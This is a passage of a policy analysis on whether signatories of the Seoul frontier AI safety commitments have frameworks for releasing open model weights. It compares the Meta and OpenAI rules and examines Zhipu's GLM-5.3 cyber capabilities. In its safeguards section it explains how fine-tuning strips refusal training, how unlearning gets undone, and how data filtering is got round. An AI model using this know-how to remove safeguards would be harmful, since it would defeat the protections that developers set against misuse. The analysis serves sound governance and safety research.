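A better rule could build on Meta's framework. For models within its scope, Meta starts red teaming for cyber, chemical and biological risks once a model reaches certain levels of performance in the relevant skills. A signatory could apply the same trigger to every model whose weights it intends to publish, running inexpensive automated tests first and expert studies only on models that score well. Most versions of Gemma or Granite would presumably need only the automated tests.

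## Which signatories publish weights, and which have published a framework?

Eight of the twenty signatories normally publish the weights of their most capable general-purpose models. Five of those eight have no public framework for severe risks, compared with three of the other twelve. The table groups the companies by release practice and counts weights published under any licence.

| Signatory | Weights it publishes | Framework for severe risks? | Latest version, or latest check |
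|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | Most capable, after a delay | No | None in July 2026 |
| Mistral AI | Most capable | No | None in July 2026 |
| MiniMax | Most capable, before M4 | No | None in December 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Most capable | No | None in December 2025 |
| IBM | Most capable | Narrower document only | December 2025 |
| Cohere | Most capable | Yes | No revision by December 2025 |
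| G42 | Most capable | Yes | No revision by December 2025 |
| NVIDIA | Most capable | Yes | No revision by December 2025 |
| 01.AI | Smaller models only | No | None in December 2025 |
| Google | Smaller models only | Yes | Updated by June 2026 |
| Meta | Smaller or older models only | Yes | Version 2, by June 2026 |
| Microsoft | Smaller models only | Yes | No revision by December 2025 |
| Naver | Smaller models only | Yes | No revision by December 2025 |
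| OpenAI | Smaller models only | Yes | Updated by June 2026 |
| xAI | Older models only | Yes | Updated by June 2026 |
| Amazon | None | Yes | No revision by December 2025 |
| Anthropic | None | Yes | Version 3.4, May 2026 or later |
| Magic | None | Yes | No revision by December 2025 |
| Inflection AI | None | No | None in December 2025 |
| Samsung Electronics | None | Narrower document only | December 2025 |

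Most of the framework column comes from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which listed twelve frameworks in December 2025. METR recorded later updates only to those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. METR left out IBM, which had summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on devices.

The largest developers have since revised their documents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which an independent panel grades nine AI companies, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Anthropic revises its framework especially often. METR's version history lists version 3.0 in February 2026, two more versions in April, another in May, and later version 3.4. Anyone checking a release against a framework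 therefore needs the version that applied on the release date.

A "yes" in the table means only that a document exists. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the twelve, found their commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether companies had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median.

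### The conflicting records on Zhipu

Zhipu, which now operates as Z.ai, almost certainly had no framework of its own when the Future of Life Institute last checked, though the institute's reports conflict. In November 2025 the institute recorded that Zhipu's framework "is published & Implementation in progress". The following month METR listed Zhipu among the companies without one. In July 2026 the institute said that the company had no published framework and urged it to publish one.

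The November entry probably repeats what Zhipu said about itself. Its wording is nearly identical to "Published & Implementation in progress", one of the possible answers in a survey that the Future of Life Institute (2025) had sent to companies. The institute says it cannot independently verify company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Nothing in either organisation's records suggests that Zhipu published a framework and then withdrew it, though that is also possible.

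The risk management framework that Zhipu and Concordia AI produced in November 2026 is the best argument for changing the entry to "yes", but it mostly gives recommendations for open-weight developers in general, whereas the Commitments call for thresholds for a signatory's own models. If Zhipu formally adopted the document and added its own thresholds, it would have a framework designed for open release, which few other signatories have.

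### The Midas Project's grades

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, put its Seoul Commitment Tracker online on 10 February 2025, the day of the Paris deadline, and publicised the findings nine days later. The scorecard covered the sixteen original signatories and found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitments. Six companies received an F. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-.

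The tracker recorded whether each company had done everything it promised in Seoul. Its letter grades were a broader judgement of how good each policy was as written and, where there was evidence, how well the company had carried it out. The Midas Project criticised even OpenAI and Microsoft for vague and incomplete risk thresholds, but credited several companies with addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

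These criteria are stricter than METR's, which explains why the two counts differ. METR lists ten of the sixteen original signatories as having a framework by December 2025. Meta is on that list but failed the Midas test, because a company can publish a framework that leaves out part of what it promised. The letter grades involve a lot of discretion and are now almost two years old, so they are better evidence of who met the deadline than of who has a good policy today.

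### Companies that publish their best weights

The table supports the suspicion that companies publishing their strongest weights are more likely to lack a framework. Five of the eight that do so lack one, compared with three of the other twelve. With only twenty companies, though, the evidence is modest. If the eight missing frameworks were distributed at random among the signatories, five or more of the open publishers would lack one about one time in nine.

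The result also depends on a few debatable classifications. Zhipu and MiniMax both introduced stronger models in late 2026. If both moved to the group that publishes only smaller or older models, three of the six remaining open publishers would lack a framework, compared with five of the other fourteen signatories, which is hardly a pattern. On the other hand, 01.AI could arguably be counted as an open publisher. It released the weights of its Yi models with up to 34 billion parameters, but kept the stronger Yi-Large and Yi-Lightning behind an API.

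The contrast is sharper for frameworks with capability thresholds. In December 2025, G42 was the only one of the eight open publishers that had such thresholds, compared with eight of the other twelve signatories. Cohere, NVIDIA and Naver, also open publishers, had frameworks without them.

Location explains part of this. All three Chinese signatories lack a framework, and two of them publish their best weights. Without the Chinese companies, three of six open publishers lack a framework, compared with two of eleven others, so the gap narrows but remains. Joining late doesn't seem to be the reason, since two of the four late signatories, NVIDIA and Magic, have frameworks. Cost isn't the only reason either, since IBM can surely afford to write a framework.

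The Commitments required a framework from every signatory, though open developers may see less need for one because their models are usually weaker than the best closed ones.

### Zhipu's GLM models

Zhipu is the most instructive case because it has begun delaying releases for safety reasons without having a framework. According to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, researchers from Tsinghua University founded the company in Beijing in 2019. It began releasing its GLM language models in 2021, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public.

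GLM-5.2, released with open weights in June 2026, brought Zhipu much more attention from security researchers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it level with leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering vulnerabilities. CAISI also evaluated the model's capabilities, security and safeguards. Popa's *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (2026) reported that a month after the release, the founder, Tang Jie, was still arguing that AI security comes from openness, not barriers.

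Zhipu was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that only selected security partners would have access under the programme, in controlled environments. Zhipu had trained the model to find vulnerabilities, but the model also became much better at exploiting them. Zhipu wrote in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that this ability "developed faster than we expected".

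Zhipu's published results explain the concern:

- On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.
- On ExploitBench, which tests whether it can develop working attacks, it scored 54.4%. GLM-5.2 had scored 24.4%, and the two American models scored 78.0% and 76.5%.
- On ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks, it solved 130 with a six-hour limit, up from 39 for GLM-5.2.

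A signatory would need these capability tests to judge whether a model had crossed a threshold, but they don't show whether the safeguards work. The model card gives no results from the two-week review. It doesn't report what the security partners tried, whether they could remove the model's refusals, or what Zhipu changed in response. It also includes no tests of whether the model could help with biological or chemical weapons.

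Most of Zhipu's safeguards would have stayed on its servers. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists them as screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training carries over with the weights. Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

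Zhipu's early release of a smaller model is another reason to doubt how much the delay achieved. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Zhipu published the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash while it was still withholding those of the main model. Artificial Analysis later rated the two models almost equal in general capability. They may not have been equally good at hacking, but if they were, anyone could have downloaded most of the main model's hacking abilities during the safety review.

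Opinions of the release differed. Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which competes with Zhipu, warned that open models with cyber skills near the best available would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". A researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying weights. Zhipu's openness had also helped defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after guardrails prevented American models from helping.

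By late 2026, Hugging Face listed 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a month and 37 compressed versions, so anything the review had missed was already widely copied. Two weeks of testing may well have been enough, but Zhipu had not said beforehand what result would make it keep the weights private, so outsiders have no stated standard to check the decision against.

Zhipu has continued to stage its releases. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reported on 23 November that GLM-5.4 was available to subscribers of Zhipu's coding service, with no full technical introduction yet. The same day, the company said it would open the API after a safety evaluation and planned to release the weights "in a responsible manner", but gave no date for the weights, according to Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致*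 (2026) reported that the API opened nine days later. A much larger model is due to follow, so Zhipu will soon face the same decision about releasing weights, with more at stake.

### MiniMax, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute

MiniMax also publishes large models. TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026) reported that developers could download M3.1 Flash from 23 October 2026, less than four weeks after MiniMax put a preview online. The company has since introduced M4, a 2.74-trillion-parameter model that it calls the most intelligent it has ever trained.

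MiniMax has made it harder to argue that its models fall outside the Commitments. When it presented the earlier M3, it said that the model "reaches frontier capability on coding and agentic tasks" and would be the only open-source model in its class. Although this was advertising and not a careful reading of the Commitments, a company that tells customers its model is at the frontier should be ready to explain how it assessed the severe risks.

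MiniMax has no framework, and therefore no published thresholds against which to compare M3.1 Flash or M4. It also gets less outside scrutiny than Zhipu, because the Future of Life Institute does not grade it.

The other two open developers without a framework matter less for now because neither has a model near the top of the rankings. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, publishes its Falcon models, including one with 180 billion parameters in 2023. As an original signatory, it had almost nine months to write a framework before the Paris deadline, while 01.AI, the investor Kai-Fu Lee's company, had three days. Both could meet this part of the pledge with a short document saying which results would trigger further tests if they built a more capable model. Magic, which has not released any weights, has published such a document.

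### The Chinese industry commitments

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed a separate pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, under the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the companies agreed to assess safety "before models and services are made public". They also promised to keep testing models throughout their lifecycle, including by red teaming, and to fix vulnerabilities promptly.

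In one respect, this wording suits open-weight release better than the Seoul text does. Putting weights online clearly makes a model public, even if people disagree about whether it counts as "deploying" the model. A July 2025 update added a promise to strengthen the assessment of how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields", and five more companies signed.

But a promise to assess a model is weaker than a promise to withhold it if the assessment goes badly. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators require developers to adopt policies with capability thresholds and planned safeguards, which suggests that they don't regard the industry pledge as a substitute. China already has a template for such a policy, a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings, and its "red lines" can trigger limits on developing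 or releasing a model.

Government rules may explain why Chinese companies have been slower to write their own safety frameworks. Since 2023, providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Those rules mainly concern content, discrimination and individual rights, not catastrophic misuse. State-linked researchers do, however, study some of the more dangerous abilities. In November 2025 a government-affiliated institute evaluated fifteen code-generating models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often non-professionals could get complete attack code from the models.

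The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called deferring entirely to government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. That seems too harsh on Zhipu since it released GLM-5.3, two months after the reviewers stopped collecting evidence. But their main recommendation, to publish a framework, still stands.

### The open developers that never signed

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, three of the most important open-weight developers, have never signed the Commitments. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the highest-scoring open model in November 2026. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the people who drafted the pledge approached Chinese companies before the summit, so the three developers' absence may not reflect a lack of interest.

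DeepSeek and Alibaba signed the Chinese commitments. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber abilities, but it has not published the evaluations. For Moonshot, the best evidence comes from American and British government institutes, which tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found that it could not run arbitrary code, the most severe outcome, on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on about 20 tasks on average. This result is reassuring about Kimi K3, but Moonshot has since released a stronger model.

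Among open developers, signatories are not clearly better prepared for severe risks than non-signatories. In the July 2026 index, Zhipu, a signatory, and Alibaba, a non-signatory, both received a D- for their safety frameworks, with overall scores of 0.88 and 0.87 on a scale where an A is worth 4. Mistral AI, which signed, and DeepSeek, which did not, both received an F for their frameworks, and Mistral's overall score was lower.

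## What do the published frameworks require before weights are released?

Meta and OpenAI promise to retrain a model before publishing its weights, to see how dangerous someone else could make it. Of the twelve signatories that have a framework, they are the only two that clearly set a separate test for open release. Seven others (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, G42, Naver and xAI) have general conditions for halting a deployment, which would apply to open-weight release if publishing weights counts as deploying. METR lists no such conditions for Cohere, NVIDIA or Magic.

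### Meta's rules for "open release"

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced its first framework on 7 April 2026, treats publishing weights as a form of deployment. Appendix I lists "open release" alongside internal use, access for vetted outsiders, trials with a small share of users, and closed release in Meta's products. This is weak evidence of what Meta meant by "deploy" in Seoul two years earlier. But if Meta now published the weights of a model it had judged too dangerous to deploy, it could hardly argue that it had not deployed the model.

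The testing depends on the kind of release Meta plans. In section 4.2, Meta promises to do "domain-specific capability training" if it is considering publishing the weights. This means retraining the model on a subject such as hacking to estimate the most it could do. Meta tests a hosted model's safeguards against people who try to get around its refusals through an API. For open weights, it adds stronger attackers who are "capable of modifying model behavior through continued training".

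Meta promises a preparedness report for each frontier release, publicly describing the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for the decision. Section 2.2.2 calls for an updated report after certain changes, and gives a move from closed deployment to open release as an example. But section 2.2.1 only requires the report to appear "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", so Meta could publish the weights first. If outsiders then found a mistake in the report, it would be too late to withdraw the model.

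The new framework also covers more models. The 2025 version applied to Meta's most advanced models, and only if they matched the best in the world. A model now counts as frontier AI if any of these is true:

- it is likely to be more capable in one of the risk areas than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models
- it is likely to be at least as advanced as a model that Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a catastrophe without safeguards
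- Meta used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it.

The second condition fixes much of the problem with a definition based on rank, because a dangerous model stays in scope even after better models come out. This definition was already in force when Meta released the small model Muse Glimmer in August 2026, so trailing the frontier was no longer enough to exempt it.

Meta's new labels for its three risk levels also seem weaker than the old ones. In 2025 they were "Stop development", "Do not release" and "Release", and they are now "Develop with Mitigations", "Deploy with mitigations" and "Deploy". The practical difference is smaller than the labels suggest, because the old framework also let Meta reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk and then release it. However, "Do not release" was easier for outsiders to check. The standard for the top level is now stricter in one respect.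 A model used to reach that level only by "uniquely" enabling a catastrophic scenario, but now it can also do so if continued development could substantially contribute to one.

Meta has also become more neutral about openness. In section 2.2 of the 2025 version, it said it intended "to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem". The same section now describes sharing weights as a benefit, provided it is consistent with the framework's processes.

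### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with open release more briefly. Under Section 3.1, testers should match the access attackers are expected to have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". Section 3.2 lists releasing weights as a change that can bring an existing model back under review, if it makes earlier reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". A safeguards report that relied on monitoring users would almost always stop being applicable once the weights were published.

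OpenAI's wording is softer than Meta's. Meta says it "will" do the extra training, whereas OpenAI mentions fine-tuning as an example of how testers "should" adapt. But OpenAI interprets the results more cautiously, treating any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", while Meta hopes to find an upper bound. OpenAI's view is safer for open weights, because people keep finding ways to get more capability from a model long after its release.

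The largest gap in the two companies' rules on open release is probably that neither says how much computing power, data or expertise it will put into the retraining. A few days' work by one engineer would arguably satisfy the wording, though months of work with specialist biologists would be far more likely to reveal a dangerous ability.

OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. According to Section 2.5 of the newer document, safeguards take account of a model's "release and distribution strategy", and OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk is too high.

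In section 2.2 of its framework, OpenAI says that many risks of harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, are best handled by monitoring after deployment rather than by testing the model beforehand. That may be sensible for ChatGPT, but if OpenAI published a model's weights, it would lose this safeguard because it couldn't monitor how people used them.

The Preparedness Framework is also due for revision. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached "Critical", the higher of the framework's two capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, still described the revision as future work, although the company already had evidence that its model Astra might be at that level. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was at Critical for cybersecurity and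 linked to the 2025 framework. The example safeguards in that version are for the lower "High" threshold, so they give little guidance on what OpenAI would require before publishing a model like Astra.

### From a test result to a release decision

Both companies follow roughly the same sequence. They test what the model can do, assign a risk level, choose safeguards, estimate the residual risk, and then decide whether to release it.

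Section 4.2.1 describes the cybersecurity tests Meta would run on a model it wanted to publish. Meta first fine-tunes the model and gives it simple capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a vulnerable system to find hidden text. If the model's chance of solving them within ten attempts is below 75% in every category, Meta rates it "moderate or lower" and doesn't need to run harder tests.

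If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and will not release it in the planned form until the harder tests are complete. The model would keep the high rating if, for example, it broke through a realistic company network from start to finish without triggering standard alarms, or if it exploited a critical flaw in widely used software.

These ratings apply to a particular kind of release. A model might stay below 75% when Meta tests it with the tools available to API users, but exceed 75% after fine-tuning. Meta could then offer the model through an API, but would have to run the harder tests before releasing the weights.

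Under section 3.3, Meta may still release a model rated high if it has put safeguards in place and confirmed that they reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". It then assesses the residual risk, usually by working through how an attacker might use the protected model (section 2.1.3). It can also consider what misuse would cost and whether attackers could get the computing power, materials or laboratories they need. Counting the need for a laboratory is reasonable, because downloading a model doesn't provide one. The cost of fine-tuning is a much weaker barrier, since one capable group can pay it and share the altered model with everyone else.

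OpenAI first runs automated tests and compares the scores with levels it set in advance. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders (section 3.3). The group can either decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research. If the model has crossed one, a Safeguards Report describes the ways severe harm could happen in the proposed deployment, what would prevent it, and the remaining risk (section 4.2). The group may then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or "alternative deployment conditions". If OpenAI had planned to release the model's weights, the obvious alternative would be to offer the model only through an API.

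Company executives make the final decision at both Meta and OpenAI. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer assigns the risk level with the Director of Alignment and Risk, and also decides whether to accept that risk, because section 2.3 requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and can do so without the Safety Advisory Group's participation (Appendix B). OpenAI's board may reverse the decision, but for an open release this is useful only before the weights go online.

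### Which safeguards survive publication?

Most of the safeguards in OpenAI's framework stop working once anyone can download the model. OpenAI groups its safeguards against malicious users by the claim they would support (Appendix C.1). "Robustness" is the claim that users can't get dangerous help from the model. "Usage monitoring" is the claim that OpenAI would stop malicious users before they did unacceptable harm, and "trust-based access" is the claim that the people with access wouldn't use the model to cause severe harm.

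| Safeguard | Claim it supports | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous material from training data | Robustness | Remains, and is relatively hard to undo |
| Training the model to refuse | Robustness | Remains until someone fine-tunes it away |
| Making the model unlearn dangerous knowledge | Robustness | Remains, but light fine-tuning can undo it |
| Steering the model's internal activity as it runs | Robustness | Lapses unless the user keeps it on |
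| Filters on requests and answers | Usage monitoring | Lapse unless the user installs them |
| Monitoring and human review | Usage monitoring | Lapse |
| Account bans | Usage monitoring | Lapse |
| Identity checks and rate limits | Trust-based access | Lapse |
| Staged access | Trust-based access | Ends when anyone can download the model |

Only robustness is left, and fine-tuning is a harder test of it than prompting. Refusal training mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge, so an attacker can restore the dangerous behaviour without teaching the model much. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself, but Tse and colleagues report that it has failed after very little retraining on unrelated material.

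Bengio and colleagues report that filtering the training data holds up better, because an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. A user can still get around it by giving the model dangerous documents to read or connecting it to a search engine. Filtering also probably suits biology better than hacking. A developer can leave out much of the literature on dangerous pathogens and still have a good general assistant, but the skills for finding a software flaw overlap heavily with ordinary programming. Meta acknowledges in section 4.2.1 that offensive and defensive cyber behaviour are hard to separate.

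Meta's other remedies for dangerous cyber skills also depend largely on hosting. They include filters, strict rate limits, identity controls, monitoring for abuse, and early access for defenders such as major software companies. Early access could still help before an open release by giving defenders time to fix flaws, but it would not reduce what attackers could do with the model afterwards.

The refusal targets for biological risk raise a similar problem. Meta says in section 4.2.2 that a model above the moderate level should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a test of requests that could support biological weapons development. The target drops to 40% under a typical set of attacks. Meta may raise the targets for riskier deployments, but it gives no separate figure for open weights. An attacker who fine-tunes away the refusals could push the score towards zero.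 If Meta includes fine-tuning among the attacks, as section 4.2 suggests it should, few published models could meet even the 40% target through refusal training alone.

In practice, the capability test largely decides whether a company can publish a model's weights. A company can still offer a hosted model that scores dangerously high if it has strong safeguards, but a model with public weights has to score low enough after fine-tuning, because few safeguards added later are reliable. Filtering the training data also helps here, since both companies test versions without the usual refusals and a filtered model should score lower on those tests. A developer that wants to publish a strong general model therefore has a good reason to filter its data from the start.

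Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says the framework's standards apply to open, API and closed models alike. If Meta does this, an open model has to be less dangerous to begin with.

Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system, is harder to fit into this scheme. Meta says in section 3.4 that the risk may be about equally likely under any type of deployment, including internal use. This is plausible for a model that escapes during development. But one of the two outcomes Meta wants to prevent is losing the ability to monitor a model as it operates, and Meta largely gives up that ability when it publishes the weights. Users can monitor their own copies, but nothing built into the weights requires it.

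### The other ten frameworks

For the remaining companies, the relevant rules are mostly general. METR's December 2025 comparison covers thresholds, safeguards and conditions for stopping, but does not cover open release as a separate topic, so some frameworks may have relevant provisions that METR didn't quote. The passages it does quote still show what a company would have to do if it treated publishing weights as deployment.

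Google DeepMind's framework uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures" (page 4). This would be a sensible starting point for open weights, because many of those measures will be absent. Amazon promises that its developers will "apply appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a threshold (page 2). For an open release, only safeguards that still work after the weights are published would be appropriate, but the quoted passage leaves that judgment to Amazon.

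Microsoft rates capabilities as low, medium, high or critical (page 5). A model can be rated low for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it "does not respond" to questions about such attacks (page 11). That is a poor basis for publishing weights, since the model may be able to answer but refuse. However, METR lists Microsoft among the seven companies that try to draw out a model's full capabilities, so Microsoft's testers may well measure what a model can do beyond its refusals. The definition would be safer if it referred only to what the model can do.

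Anthropic's framework links each capability threshold to a set of required safeguards. METR quoted version 2.2, which Anthropic has since replaced, so the current wording may differ. For now, Anthropic's and Amazon's frameworks have little bearing on open release, because neither company publishes weights.

G42's framework matters more because the company publishes its most capable models. The framework sets capability thresholds for biological threats and offensive hacking, and a model that exceeds them needs "substantially enhanced safeguards" (p. 4). METR also lists G42 among the companies with conditions for halting both deployment and development. Naver has conditions for halting deployment too, but it has no capability thresholds, so it is harder to tell when those conditions would apply.

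Cohere, NVIDIA and Magic say the least in their frameworks about when a release must stop. NVIDIA and Magic do set conditions for halting development, which would stop a sufficiently dangerous model before release. Magic also promises to develop detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before it deploys frontier coding models. Magic has released no weights, so the gap in its framework is mostly theoretical.

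The gap is more serious for NVIDIA and Cohere, which publish their most capable models. NVIDIA's risk categories depend partly on a model's intended use, but people who download a model choose their own uses, so an NVIDIA assessment could miss the most dangerous use. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, most of which are not the catastrophic harms that the Seoul thresholds were meant to address. METR lists Cohere under neither kind of halting condition.

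Of the three companies that publish their best weights and have a framework, only G42 has conditions for halting deployment. Meta and OpenAI, which keep their strongest models closed, have the most detailed rules on open release.

### How predictable are the decisions?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that vague commitments in all twelve frameworks make it difficult to predict what companies will do. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies and analyses risks, applies safeguards, and governs its decisions. The table shows the overall scores and the scores for the two parts most relevant to a release decision.

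| Framework | Rule that would reach an open release | Overall | Safeguards | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | General halting condition | 34% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | Separate test | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | General halting condition | 24% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta (2025 version) | Separate test in the 2026 version | 21% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | General halting condition | 20% | 27% | 12% |
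| Microsoft | General halting condition | 18% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | General halting condition | 18% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | General halting condition | 16% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | Condition for halting development only | 16% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | Condition for halting development only | 11% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | General halting condition | 10% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | No halting condition | 8% | 12% | 7% |

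The median score was 18%. SaferAI gave less credit for phrases such as "may consider" than for firm promises, and found that most companies used such phrases even for major steps like pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The frameworks also often left unclear who made the final decision or had a veto.

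This vagueness is a bigger problem for open release. If a company interprets "appropriate safeguards" too loosely for a hosted model, critics can object and the company can tighten them. Published weights can't be recalled, so outsiders need to know beforehand what result would make the company withhold them. Meta's 75% test for hacking comes closest to specifying such a result, although it only triggers further testing.

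Flexible wording is reasonable in part, because tests for dangerous capabilities are still developing and a company that fixes its methods too early may be stuck with a bad test. SaferAI accepts that discretion may be practical for this reason. It also describes its own criteria as an aspirational benchmark, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean that the company does a third of what is necessary. But uncertainty about the right test doesn't excuse a company from saying who decides, or whether it will fine-tune a model before publishing it.

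The scores measure only whether a framework describes a practice, not whether the practice is good or the company follows it. Reviewers had to use their judgement, and SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. Two of the scored documents are now out of date. Meta's replacement would probably do better on governance, since it names the executives responsible for risk decisions and promises to protect employees who report breaches.

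## May a company release weights because similar models are already available?

The Commitments probably let a company count only the risk that its own model adds, but they make no exception for what rivals have already released. This matters most for open weights, because a common defence of publishing a capable model is that people can already download a similar one.

Company frameworks allow this argument in two ways. A marginal-risk clause counts only the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and models allow. An availability clause lets a company relax its requirements because a comparable model is available elsewhere. Suppose a model could help a novice make a known chemical weapon, and a rival has already published the weights of a model that gives the same help. A company with a marginal-risk clause could conclude that its model adds almost no risk and so passes its risk test.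 A company with an availability clause would still consider the model dangerous, but could release it with weaker safeguards than it would otherwise require.

### Meta: from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute"

In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario (a way a catastrophe could happen) if the company could not reduce the risk. Read literally, this is a very permissive marginal-risk clause. A model can't uniquely enable a scenario if an equally capable one is already public, so only the first developer to reach a dangerous ability could fail the test. At the next risk level down, where Meta would not release a model, the test was whether the model gave "significant uplift" towards the scenario.

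Meta also took existing tools into account when deciding which dangers to consider. It considered only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that nobody could currently bring about with "existing tools and resources". If another company's open model made an attack possible, Meta could arguably drop that attack from the framework. Meta also said that the safeguards it chose would reflect "the mitigations that have been applied to existing models in the same class". This comes close to an availability clause, because a rival's weak safeguards could become a reason for Meta to use weak ones.

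Meta changed much of this in April 2026. The main standard is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which Meta defines as "a material factor" in the outcome, whereas a uniquely enabling model is "an essential controlling factor". A model can be a material factor in an attack even if the attacker could have used a different one, so the availability of similar models is a weaker argument under the new standard. An outcome now counts as net new if people could not bring it about "without access to general-purpose AI", so a rival's model can no longer take it out of scope. Meta also deleted the phrase about safeguards on existing models.

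Some of the old approach remains, as "uniquely enable" still appears in one of the two routes to Meta's highest risk level. Meta also defines an uplift study as a comparison with a control group that has existing resources, including "existing AI models". If that group already has a strong open model, the study will probably find little uplift, and Meta could conclude that its own model does not contribute substantially. Meta may therefore count other AI models when it measures dangers, even though it ignores them when deciding which dangers to consider.

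### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI gives section 4.3 of its Preparedness Framework the heading "Marginal risk", but the provision is really an availability clause. It applies if another developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", on three conditions:

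- OpenAI assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

When OpenAI announced the framework in April 2025, it summarised the clause as "we may adjust our requirements". The line immediately drew criticism (Fortune, 2025).

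The condition that OpenAI stay more protective substantially limits open release. Suppose a rival publishes the weights of a model with High biological capability. OpenAI could loosen the filters on its hosted model and still be more protective than a rival with no filters. But if OpenAI published the weights of an equally capable model, anyone could fine-tune away its refusals too, and OpenAI would struggle to show that its safeguards were better. It would probably need a durable safeguard that the rival lacked, such as filtered training data.

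OpenAI's biological threshold also makes the clause harder to use quietly. The baseline is fixed at 2021, so a model that only matches a rival's published model still crosses the threshold. OpenAI would therefore have to admit that the model was dangerous before arguing for weaker safeguards.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could also give weight to a rival's release in an ordinary decision about safeguards, without publicly acknowledging it. Under section 4.2, the group considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI attaches none of the three conditions to that judgement.

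### The other five companies

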